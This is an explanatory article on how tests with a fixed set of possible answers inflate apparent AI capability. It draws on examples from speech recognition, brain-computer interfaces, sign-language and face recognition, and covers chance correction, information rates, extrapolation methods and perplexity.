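# Closed-vocabulary accuracy and the overestimation of AI capability

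## What closed-vocabulary accuracy measures

Closed-vocabulary accuracy is the share of items a system gets right on a test where every right answer belongs to a set the tester fixed beforehand. The set might hold ten digits, fifty words, four options under an exam question or thirty whole sentences. On an open-vocabulary test, the right answer can be any word, sentence or reply, or can come from a set so large that it covers nearly all ordinary use. A dictionary of 125,000 English words therefore counts as open, even though it is finite.

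Language-model researchers also use "closed vocabulary" to describe a model whose stock of words, or fragments of words, never changes. A modern chatbot is closed in that sense but can still write anything, because it spells out unfamiliar words from fragments. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know whether the test is closed.

Some of the oldest examples come from speech recognition. In 1952 a machine at Bell Labs recognised the ten spoken digits, from a single speaker, with 97% to 99% accuracy. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the machine stored one sound pattern per digit, compared each incoming word with all ten, and picked the pattern that correlated best. Under that rule, it would label any sound as a digit, even a cough. The same textbook lists digit recognition as a task solved long ago, and describes transcribing open conversation,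 with a vocabulary of 60,000 words or more, as much harder. Anyone who took the 1952 figure as a measure of speech recognition in general would have thought the technology was decades more advanced than it was.

### Three kinds of closed test

The tightest restriction is a fixed list of sentences. Suppose a tester writes thirty sentences, including "the kettle is on the stove", has a volunteer read each one ten times, and uses a decoder to identify which sentence the volunteer is reading. If no other sentence on the list starts with "the kettle", a decoder that recognizes those two words can fill in the remaining four from the list without decoding them.

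In other tests, each answer must come from a small set of labels. For example, a program receives a one-second recording and must output "yes", "no" or "stop". Multiple-choice exams also work this way, with the letters A to D as the labels.

In a templated task, the tester creates questions by filling slots in a fixed pattern, such as "[Name] has [number] apples and gives away [number]. How many are left?" This produces thousands of questions that look different but all require a single subtraction. Because there can be many possible answers, it is harder to notice how narrow the task is than when a task has only three labels.

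### Accuracy, word error rate and chance

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. That works for labels. For running text, where an output can be partly right, speech researchers use word error rate (WER). They line up the output with the true text, find the smallest number of word edits that would turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the true text:

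WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the true text)

Suppose the true sentence is "please bring me a glass of water" and the system returns "please ring me glass of cold water". The system has substituted "ring" for "bring", deleted "a" and inserted "cold". Three edits over seven words make a WER of 43%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%, so "97% of words correct" is a slightly loose way to report a WER of 3%. WER also weights all words equally, so omitting "a" raises it as much as omitting "water".

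Vocabulary is only one of the things that affect accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin report that roughly the best systems of 2023 and 2024 had error rates of 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings and 25.5% on dinner-party talk recorded by distant microphones, both with an open vocabulary.

Any accuracy figure needs a chance level beside it, meaning the accuracy that guessing would reach without using the input. With 50 equally common words, chance is 2%. If the labels are not equally common the figure rises: when 70 of 100 recordings contain "no", a program that always answers "no" scores 70% without listening. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* shows why both numbers matter. In that work (2025), researchers recorded brain activity from outside the skull while people took in language, and their decoder picked the right word out of 50 in 20% of cases. That is ten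 times chance, so the recordings clearly carry information about words. It is also wrong four times out of five. (Chance-corrected accuracy, a rescaling in which guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, puts both facts into one number.)

A system can also receive out-of-vocabulary input, where the right answer lies outside the set. If a patient's decoder has a 50-word vocabulary that doesn't include "ambulance", it will decode an attempt to say "ambulance" as something else, however good the sensors are. A closed test excludes such input by design, so its score doesn't include these errors.

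### Output, test items and training data

A vocabulary restriction can apply to what the system may output, what the tester presents, or what the training data contained. A test can be open in one of these respects and closed in another. Research on brain–computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into text or movement, includes examples of most combinations.

In *Brain-to-text*, Herff and colleagues (2015) decoded spoken phrases from brain recordings. For one analysis, they limited the system's dictionary to 10 words, including the test words. The decoder then identified individual speech sounds significantly better than randomised models did, with over 50% correct in the best session. This is good evidence that the recordings contain information about speech, but the decoder did not have to find the right words among all those a speaker might have used.

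The decoder in *Machine translation of cortical activity to text with an encoder–decoder framework* (Makin, Moses and Chang, 2020), by contrast, wrote out English sentences word by word, but the sentences came from a restricted set. Each participant read 30 to 50 sentences aloud several times. The researchers trained the decoder on some of the readings and tested it on another, so the test used new brain recordings of sentences the decoder had already seen in training. Average WER fell as low as 3%.

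*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reports on an implant in a participant who can no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The training sentences came from a collection of telephone conversations and included none of the test sentences. The WER still depended on vocabulary size, at 9.1% when the system chose from 50 words and 23.8% when it chose from 125,000. A reader who saw only the first figure would expect roughly one word in eleven to be wrong, but in unrestricted English it was nearly one in four. Vocabulary size is itself only a rough measure of how much a test restricts the answer, because grammar and habit rule out most words at any point in a sentence. Perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next words, is a better measure of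 that restriction.

How open a vocabulary is also depends on whether one looks at letters or words. Metzger and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, had a man with paralysis silently attempt to say code words for letters, such as "alpha" for "a". The decoder had to distinguish only 26 letters, but the system used them to spell sentences from a 1,152-word vocabulary, with a median of 6.13% of characters wrong. In simulations with more than 9,000 words, the error rate rose only to 8.23%. A system with a small label set can therefore have a broad ability if the labels combine to form everything else.

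The choice of test items can matter even when a system can output almost any word. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS who used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. The system got 99.2% of words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary when he copied sentences from a screen. At home, where he said whatever he wanted, it got 53.3% of his 183,060 sentences completely right.

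The contrast is smaller than it looks because one figure counts words and the other counts whole sentences. His sentences averaged nearly 11 words. If errors were independent, 99.2% accuracy per word would leave about 92% of such sentences free of errors. He also came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was less tiring but scored 96.5% on the copying task. At that rate, about 68% of sentences would be free of errors. The home record also includes months of use with older, weaker decoders, and he often ran several sentences together. Still, the home figure is the better starting point for judging how the device performs in conversation at home.

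### From a measurement to a claim

Going from the measurement "97% of words correct on these 50 sentences" to the capability claim "decodes speech" means inferring that the system would do about as well on speech in general. That inference depends on assuming that the 50 sentences are a fair stand-in for speech in general. A closed set puts this assumption in doubt, because the system may have gotten part of the answer from the set itself.

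Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the same structure to AI tests in general. Their example is a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. From the measured score of 75%, one might infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a modest step, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which is a much larger step and needs far more evidence. They separate criteria, which a tester can measure directly (accuracy on a particular textbook), from constructs, which nobody can measure directly (mathematical reasoning). On their view, a score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one.

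A word error rate of 3% on the 50 sentences is strong evidence that the decoder will recognise the same sentences tomorrow. It is weaker evidence that the decoder will recognise new sentences made from the same words, and hardly any evidence that it will recognise a conversation about car insurance.

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what its name refers to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. About 40% of the benchmarks used multiple choice for at least part of the test, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching pushes designers towards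 questions with short, predictable answers, though it is not a fault in itself.

More recent evidence suggests that a benchmark's name carries little information about what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that tests with the same label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", rank models no more alike than tests with different labels. If the labels were accurate, tests that share a label should agree more. Perhaps better models are better at everything, and each test tracks overall quality. In that case, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark would still be no special evidence of reasoning.

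The habit of reading broad abilities into finite tests is older than chatbots. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers treated progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as progress towards general vision and general language understanding. The paper argues that any such collection is specific and finite, and that adding categories can never make it cover the whole world.

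*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that readers without time to examine a test's design ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The second question matters most for closed-vocabulary results, because the restriction is often in the methods section but missing from the headline.

### Why researchers use closed sets

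Closed tests still have a legitimate purpose in brain-implant research, where data are scarce. Willett and colleagues spent an average of 140 minutes per test day collecting data and training the decoder, and had 10,850 sentences by the end. Developers of ordinary speech recognisers, by contrast, can download more than 1,000 hours of read audiobooks. When every sentence takes a sick person effort, a short list that the participant can repeat many times may be the only way to get a working decoder. A short list can also be useful to the participant, since 50 well-chosen words are enough for some simple everyday sentences.

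Closed sets also make grading easier, because a tester who chose the sentence knows the right answer. In the home study by Card and colleagues, only the participant knew what he had meant to say, so he had to rate his own sentences. Fixed tasks and scoring also let rival groups compare methods. According to Raji and colleagues, such shared tasks took hold in speech recognition and machine translation from the 1980s, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. They report that researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour.

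A small vocabulary is a sensible first step if researchers then move to a larger one. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), researchers started their participant on a 50-word vocabulary and moved to 125,000 words the next day. Within 16 hours of use, the system identified 97.3% of the words he attempted.

Sometimes researchers have a narrower question. Willett and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the brain were worth recording from, so they used a simple classifier to identify which of 50 words their participant was attempting. Its accuracy was 94% with signals from one area of the motor cortex, but stayed below 12% with signals from part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with speech production. They dropped the second area from the rest of their analysis.

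## How accuracy depends on the number of possible answers

Picking the right answer 95% of the time is much easier with two options than with fifty. The simplest adjustment is to remove lucky guesses. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Its accuracy p is then s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

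s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

On a four-option exam, a score of 70% becomes 60%. With two options, 95% becomes 90%, and with fifty it hardly changes. (If some labels are more common than others, the score from always giving the commonest label should replace 1/k.)

This correction accounts only for guessing. A speech recogniser that can detect only the first sound of each word would get every word right if the only possible words were "bread" and "milk", so there would be no lucky guesses to remove. If "butter", "beans" and "beer" were added, it would have to guess among four words whenever it detected a "b". Its accuracy would fall to 40%, or 25% after correction, even though the recogniser itself hadn't changed. The two-word test was easier because its words start with different sounds, and chance correction doesn't adjust for that.

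### Bits per answer

Researchers who build brain–computer interfaces often convert accuracy into bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. Their usual formula, which they associate with the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw, gives the bits per selection for N options and accuracy P:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information a perfect selection would convey. The other two terms are negative. They subtract the uncertainty that remains once the output is known, about whether it is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 options the user meant. For 95% accuracy with two options, the formula gives 1 − 0.070 − 0.216, or about 0.71 bits. At chance level, it gives zero.

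| Options | Accuracy | Chance-corrected | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 95% | 95% | 5.08 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 3.98 |
| 50 | 20% | 18% | 0.43 |

A decoder that is right half the time with 1,000 options conveys over five times as much information per answer as one that is right 95% of the time with two. The last row has the same figures as the non-invasive word decoder in the previous section. That decoder scored ten times chance, but by this measure it conveys less information per word than a fairly reliable yes/no switch.

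Multiplying the bits per selection by the number of selections per minute gives the information transfer rate. A two-option switch at 95% accuracy and 20 selections a minute carries about 14 bits a minute. The 1,000-option decoder, at 50% accuracy, reaches about 16 bits a minute with only four selections. That rate is a theoretical limit, though, and a user who sees the wrong word half the time may not be able to achieve it.

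The formula also assumes that all options are equally likely and equally easy to recognise, that every wrong option is an equally likely mistake, and that each selection is independent of the next. Real tests often violate these assumptions. Suppose a patient means "no" 90% of the time, and a broken device always outputs "no". The formula gives 0.53 bits per answer, although the device conveys no information. The formula can also give too low a value. If a 50-word decoder confuses each word only with one known lookalike, 95% accuracy conveys 5.36 bits rather than the 5.08 the formula gives, because a listener who sees the wrong word can work out the right one. Speech researchers use perplexity instead because words in ordinary sentences are far from equally likely.

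A two-option test can measure at most one bit of information per answer, however good the system is. Converting a score to bits describes performance on that test, but doesn't show how well the system would do with more options.

### Predicting accuracy on a larger set

Sometimes nobody can run the larger test, so researchers have to extrapolate from a smaller one. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues built a decoder that used brain scans to identify which of 1,750 photographs a person was looking at, with over 75% accuracy. They estimated that the set would have to grow to around three billion photographs before accuracy fell below 10%. In *How many faces can be recognized?*, Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016) cite this estimate as a reason to justify such extrapolations rigorously, and they prove a result that does so under certain conditions.

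Take a face recogniser with a photograph of Ann. It scores every person on its list for resemblance to the photograph and picks the highest score. Let U be the probability that Ann's score beats that of one rival, picked at random from the whole population. If the list contains Ann and k − 1 independently chosen rivals, she beats all of them with probability U^(k−1). Some photographs are clearer than others, so U varies, and the expected accuracy is the average over photographs:

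expected accuracy with k options = E[U^(k−1)]

The average of U^(k−1) is the (k − 1)th moment of U. As a check, if a system ignores its input, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this average is 1/k, which is chance accuracy.

With two options, the expected accuracy is the average of U. A two-option test doesn't measure how U varies from item to item, but that variation greatly affects accuracy when there are many options. For example, two systems can both score 99% with two options even though U is 0.99 on every item for one (the "even" system), while for the other (the "patchy" system) it is 1 on 90% of items and 0.9 on the rest.

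| Options | Even system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 14% | 90% |

For every item, the even system ranks a few wrong answers in the population above the right one, and a longer list is more likely to include one of them. The patchy system has trouble with only a tenth of its items, so its accuracy stops falling once it gets all of those wrong. Even with ten options, the two systems' scores are less than three points apart, a difference that a test with a few hundred items could easily miss. A score on a small set of options therefore doesn't determine the score on a large set, and no standard discount would convert one into the other.

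We can learn more from the rank of the right answer on each item. If Ann outscores 95 of the 99 rivals on a list, we can calculate how often she would win on shorter lists taken from it. Doing this for every item gives an accuracy curve up to the size of the test, which we can use to estimate the distribution of U and extend the curve. Extending it to very large sets is difficult because accuracy there depends on values of U very close to 1. An item whose right answer beats all 19 rivals on a 20-option test might have a U of 0.95 or 0.9999, and we can't tell which from the test.

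### When the prediction fails

The result holds only if the labels are a random sample from the population of labels. If a researcher chooses 50 words because they sound different from one another, a random word from the dictionary will be easier to confuse with the correct answer than any other word on the list, and the predicted accuracy will be too high. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the original classes could all be well separated and the new ones nearly indistinguishable, or the reverse. Without random sampling, accuracy on the small set puts no useful bounds on accuracy with the new classes.

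The system must also score each label independently of the others. A recogniser that compares a new photograph with one stored photograph per person does this. Most neural networks don't, because they train on all labels jointly, so adding labels changes every score. For these networks the predicted accuracy can be too low, because a network trained on more labels may learn features that distinguish all of them better.

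Their test on characters from Telugu, a script used in southern India, shows how much classifiers can differ. They trained five types of classifier on 20 characters and on 400:

| Classifier | 20 characters | 400 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.4% | 59.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.7% | 60.1% |
| Logistic regression | 92.2% | 71.1% |
| Support vector machine | 86.0% | 54.5% |

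Nearest neighbours was four points more accurate than logistic regression on 20 characters but 12 points less accurate on 400. The deep network's accuracy fell by less than one point between 20 and 400 characters, and reusing its 20-character score predicted its 400-character score better than any of the paper's three extrapolation methods did. These methods can forecast poorly even for a classifier that meets the separate-scoring condition. Naive Bayes meets it, but the three methods predicted 66%, 77% and 88% accuracy, and the classifier scored 60%.

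Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, developed a better method and also tried it on faces, using two photographs each of 1,672 people. A fixed network turned each photograph into a list of 128 numbers, and the recogniser matched each test photograph to the person whose stored photograph had the closest numbers. This setup meets the separate-scoring condition, and the smaller sets of people were random samples. When Zheng and colleagues predicted the accuracy for all 1,672 people, the typical error was 11 percentage points with samples of 100 people and 5 points with samples of 400. Kay's older method did better on this task, with typical errors of 5 and 2 points.

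On Telugu characters, the new method's forecasts from 100 characters to 400 were within about five points of the actual accuracy for all three classifiers tested. From 20 characters to 400, it predicted 88% for logistic regression, which scored 71%. Two variants of Kay's method predicted 49% and 39% for the deep network, which scored 98.6%. Each result comes from a single draw of characters, so another draw might have ranked the methods differently. Still, forecasting seems manageable when the number of options quadruples, but not when it grows 20-fold from such a small base.

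Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, got more stable forecasts by combining the accuracy curve with the raw scores. In simulations, they extrapolated from 100 classes to 2,000 with a median error below five points in almost every setting. On real photographs, faces and brain scans, their errors were 18% to 32% smaller than those of the 2017 method, although Kay's method still did better on faces. They note that the choice of initial classes adds considerable noise. If the first hundred happen to be unusually easy, the forecast starts too high and is hard to correct.

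### Signs: from 100 to 2,000

Measuring accuracy at several vocabulary sizes avoids the need to extrapolate, but it has its own problems. *Word-level Deep Sign Language Recognition from Video* (2019) introduced WLASL, a collection of short videos, each showing one American Sign Language sign, with subsets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 2,000 signs. When allowed ten guesses per video, I3D, a standard video-recognition network, included the right sign for 89.9% of videos in the 100-sign subset, 87.0% with 300 signs, 84.3% with 1,000 and 66.3% with 2,000. The researchers concluded that results on small vocabularies do not reflect performance on large ones.

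Lucky guesses explain almost none of the fall in accuracy. Ten random guesses would include the right sign 10% of the time with 100 signs and 0.5% of the time with 2,000. Correcting for lucky guesses shrinks the fall from 24 percentage points to 23.

The number of training examples per sign also changes along the curve. The researchers ranked signs by how many videos they had, so the 100-sign subset has about twice as many training examples per sign as the full set. They also tested the network trained on all 2,000 signs on the videos from the 100-sign subset. It scored 72.1%, compared with 89.9% for the network trained on those 100 signs alone. About 18 points of the 24-point drop therefore come from having more signs to learn and choose between. The other six arise because the additional signs are harder or have fewer examples.

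Accuracy has risen substantially since then. In the comparison in *LA-Sign* (2026), which allows only one guess, I3D gets 56.1% on 300 signs and 32.5% on 2,000, while the new system gets 88.7% and 64.7%. Both scores rose by more than 32 points, so the gap between the two set sizes is still about 24 points. Someone who followed only the 300-sign test would now think the task was close to solved.

Small sets of possible answers can also hide which system is better. *MoGloss* (2026) compares a new system with an earlier one, Uni-Sign, under the same conditions. Uni-Sign is more accurate on 100 signs (84.5% to 83.7%) but less accurate on 2,000 (47.3% to 52.2%). The 100-sign test has only 258 videos, so Uni-Sign's lead there is two videos.

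A curve of accuracy against set size is meaningful only when the rest of the test stays fixed, so comparisons between different papers or datasets are much less reliable. LA-Sign's table lists Uni-Sign at 63.5% on the same 2,000 signs, 16 points above the MoGloss reproduction, which used different training data. The MoGloss system does better on a collection with more signs, scoring 78.0% on the 2,731 signs of ASL Citizen, where chance is 0.04%. That collection has about 15 training videos per sign, roughly twice as many as WLASL's full set.

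Javorek, Honzík and colleagues (2026), in *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, tested each model on the same videos and changed only the information in the prompt about the possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 with no special training for the task, named the right sign in 23.9% of videos when it could answer with any word. Telling it the name of the dataset made no difference. When the prompt listed all 300 possible signs, its accuracy rose to 32.3%. Without the list, nearly half its answers were words outside the set. The list helped other models much less. One version of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, rose only from 0.45% to 1.5%, and it answered "about", the first word on the alphabetical list, for 457 of the 668 videos.

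A specialised system that can output only those 300 signs gets about 90%. It is the better tool for a task limited to those signs, but it cannot output any others. Everyday signing also runs many signs together. MoGloss reports that when its model translated continuous signing into English, it scored between 10 and 28 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation on three test sets.

### Faces: up to 12 million

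Researchers have varied the number of possible answers most widely in face identification. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) took algorithms with near-perfect results on the leading test of the time and gave them far more people to choose from. Each algorithm had to match a photograph of a celebrity to another photograph of the same person, mixed in with up to a million photographs of strangers, or "distractors". The top algorithms all found the right face more than 95% of the time with ten distractors, but with a million, the algorithms' success rates ranged from 34% to 73%. On a set of photographs taken years apart, Google's FaceNet still found the right face 75% of the time, while its nearest competitor did so 53% of the time and the rest less than 30%.

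People find this hard too. *MegaFace* (2015), an earlier version of the work, reports an experiment in which crowdworkers searched for a face among 10,000 distractors. Their first choice was right 23.9% of the time, although the right face was among their top ten in 91% of searches.

The MegaFace test comes closer to the conditions of the extrapolation theorem than the sign-language tests do, because the distractors were random samples and the algorithms compared faces one pair at a time. It also shows that U can vary widely between photographs in real systems. If every photograph had the same U, 95% accuracy with ten distractors would imply 0.6% with 1,000 and practically zero with a million. With a million distractors, the best algorithms still found about seven faces in ten, so for most photographs they rated almost no distractor as a closer match than the correct celebrity.

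Within a few years, set size had almost stopped mattering for good photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), by the US standards agency NIST, covers searches of police mugshots from 12 million people. The best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. Another leading algorithm left the right person out of its top 50 in 0.04% of searches among 640,000 people and 0.06% among 12 million. The contrast with MegaFace is partly due to the photographs, since mugshots are posed and evenly lit. But NIST also found that error rates had fallen a hundredfold since 2010, mainly because developers had switched to deep neural networks.

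Even a gallery of 12 million is a closed set if the person is certain to be in it. In a check for duplicate driving licences, most searches should find nobody, so the system needs a similarity threshold below which it reports no match. NIST criticises MegaFace's main measure for leaving out such a threshold. It found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

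Recent results are also strong by this stricter standard. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* gives miss rates from the agency's 2024 results of 0.10% for SenseTime and 0.15% for NEC, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for an unlisted person produces a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that ranked first in NIST's 12-million-person mugshot test, announced in August 2026 that it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

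## Vocabulary, grammar and perplexity in speech recognition

A face recogniser has to compare each photograph with everyone in its gallery, but a speech recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary rarely has to choose among all 1,000, because the preceding words usually rule out most of them. Someone who says "turn the volume" to a radio will almost certainly go on with "up" or "down", however many words the radio can recognise. So a test with a 1,000-word vocabulary can be easier than one with a 250-word vocabulary.

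### Perplexity

In the 1970s, speech researchers at IBM introduced perplexity to measure how much choice remains once the earlier words are known. Zue, in *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* (1991), defines it for a text of N words as:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability of each word given all the words before it, according to a grammar or a statistical model of the language. H is the average information per word, in bits. If every word is one of k equally likely options, the perplexity is k, so a string of random digits has a perplexity of 10.

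Suppose a voice-controlled house accepts only four-word commands: "open" or "close", then "the", then one of 500 objects, then "now" or "slowly". The vocabulary has 505 words and allows 2 × 1 × 500 × 2 = 2,000 commands. If all are equally likely, H is log₂(2,000)/4, or 2.74 bits, and the perplexity is 6.7. By this measure, the 505-word task is easier than recognising random digits. If half of all commands were about the door, with the rest spread evenly over the other 499 objects, the perplexity would fall to 3.7.

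An older measure, the branching factor, is the average number of words that can come next. For the house it is (2 + 1 + 500 + 2)/4, or about 126, because the slot with 500 options dominates the average. Perplexity handles this better, but it is still an average over easy and hard words. A recogniser that got every object wrong and everything else right would have a WER of only 25%, but it would get every command wrong.

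### Harpy and the ARPA goals

The best-known example of a large vocabulary with a tight grammar is Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University. In 1971 a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell set goals for a five-year speech programme at ARPA, the defence agency now called DARPA. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, the group first considered aiming for a 10,000-word system that would work over the telephone by 1973, but decided that three years wasn't enough and set a much more modest goal for 1976.

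| | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Task | Constrained, with a highly artificial grammar | Searching a collection of documents |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Recording | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Tuning | Slight, for each speaker | 20 to 30 sentences per speaker |
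| Semantic errors | Under 10% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | About 28 million |

A semantic error is a sentence that the system misinterprets, so that it would carry out the wrong request; a wrong word that doesn't change the request doesn't count. Harpy got about 91% of 184 test sentences right word for word. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives its word error rate as 3%. The sentences averaged about seven words, so if word errors had been independent, only about 81% of sentences would have been free of them. The errors clustered, as one would expect from a system that could output only complete permitted sentences. When Harpy went wrong, it tended to choose a different sentence, with several wrong words at once.

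Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), explain how Harpy worked. Before recognition began, a program turned the grammar into a network of words in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a small graph of its possible pronunciations and adjusted the joins between words, since people pronounce words differently when they run them together. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

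Harpy divided recorded speech into short segments and moved through the network from left to right. At each segment it extended every surviving route by one node, scored how well the sounds matched, and dropped routes that scored too far below the best one. This method, called beam search, usually checked only about 3% of the nodes. A sentence outside the grammar had no route, so Harpy could at best return the permitted sentence that sounded most like it.

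Reddy also tested Harpy on strings of digits, where its WER was 2%. A vocabulary 100 times as large had added only one percentage point. In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues at IBM published figures that help explain this:

| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy's document search | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |
| IBM's Raleigh task | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| IBM's laser task | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |

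Harpy's task had a lower perplexity than random digits, and less than a third of that of IBM's laser task, which had almost the same number of words. (The laser task used text from patents. The Raleigh task used an artificial grammar that produced sentences like "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol".)

The first two rows allow a direct test of which measure is better. Harpy's task should be four or five times as hard as the Raleigh task judging by vocabulary or branching factor, but slightly easier judging by perplexity. Bahl and colleagues, also at IBM, ran the same type of recogniser on both tasks. It got 0.6% of words wrong on the Raleigh task and 0.1% on Harpy's. For the laser task, Zue reports that the best WER at the time was 9%.

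The perplexity of an artificial grammar depends on how likely each permitted sentence is. The 1977 paper showed how to find the probabilities that maximize perplexity, and Bahl and colleagues gave a figure of 4.53 for Harpy's task. Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), recalled a figure of about 2. All three figures are below 10, but those from the 1970s are more trustworthy because Jelinek gave the task the name of a later one about naval ships.

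### What the other systems showed

Three other systems took part in ARPA's final evaluation in 1976. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, had a semantic error rate of 9% with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a looser one. HWIM, from Bolt Beranek and Newman, had a 1,097-word vocabulary for planning trips and an error rate of 56%. A system from the Systems Development Corporation had a 1,000-word vocabulary and an error rate of 76%. All four systems, including Harpy, had vocabularies of about the same size, but the two with the highest error rates had the tasks with the highest branching factors, 196 for HWIM and 105 for the Systems Development Corporation's system. Erman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, because the speakers, recording conditions and tasks all differed and none of the systems was fully developed.

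A cleaner but very small experiment used Hearsay-II alone. With the stricter grammar, the system misunderstood two of 34 sentences when it had 250 words and four when it had 1,011. With a looser grammar and fewer than 1,011 words, it misunderstood seven, although the looser grammar had a lower branching factor on the test sentences. Erman and colleagues suggest that Harpy's grammar concentrated its choices in a few places, like the 500 objects in the voice-controlled house, while the looser one spread uncertainty over the whole sentence.

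Harpy did what its designers had promised, and the published goals had included its restrictions from the start. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research of a five-year prediction coming true on time and within budget. He also acknowledged that Harpy's method would be hard to extend to vocabularies of over 10,000 words and more complex grammars. Anyone who remembered only "1,000 words, 5% errors" would have missed this limitation. When IBM's group switched from artificial grammars to office correspondence with a 5,000-word vocabulary in about 1978, it had to train the system separately for each reader and ask readers to pause between words.

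Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist who had served on Newell's study group, published the standard review of the programme in 1977, after ARPA had ended it. The agency funded no direct successor, and US government funding for speech recognition largely stopped until the mid-1980s. Historians disagree about why. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* repeats a list of AI's funding crises that includes DARPA's "frustration" with the Carnegie Mellon work, but dates this frustration to 1971–75, before the final test. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames earlier attacks by John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer who had accused the field of chasing money with impressive demonstrations. These accounts offer little evidence that ARPA rejected Harpy because its grammar was too narrow.

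Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s on the condition that rival groups test their systems on the same data, with NIST doing the scoring. That produced a series of shared tests, each meant to be harder than the last.

### From digits to conversation

*Performance vs. Perplexity* lists typical results on these tests as of about 2000, together with a formula from William Fisher of NIST:

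WER ≈ −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity)

The last column below applies the formula to each task.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Actual WER | Fisher's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 | 11 | about 0% | 10% |
| Spoken letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% | 21% |
| Resource Management (queries about naval ships) | 1,000 | 60 | 4% | 26% |
| ATIS (queries about air travel) | 1,800 | 12 | 4% | 11% |
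| *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% | 37–39% |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% | 37–39% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% | 31–34% |

The formula works for conversation but overshoots on all other kinds of speech, perhaps because Fisher fitted it to conversational recordings. On Resource Management it overshoots by 22 points. This makes it unsuitable for predicting a score on one kind of speech from a score on another.

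Perplexity is much more informative when everything else stays fixed. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* (2013) describes an experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen, who ran one recogniser on the same *Wall Street Journal* recordings four times. They kept the vocabulary at about 5,000 words and changed only the language model, which estimates which words are likely to come next.

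| What the language model used | Perplexity | WER |
|---|---|---|
| The previous two words | 58 | 5.1% |
| The previous word | 110 | 7.4% |
| Only how common each word is | 742 | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 4,987 | 69.2% |

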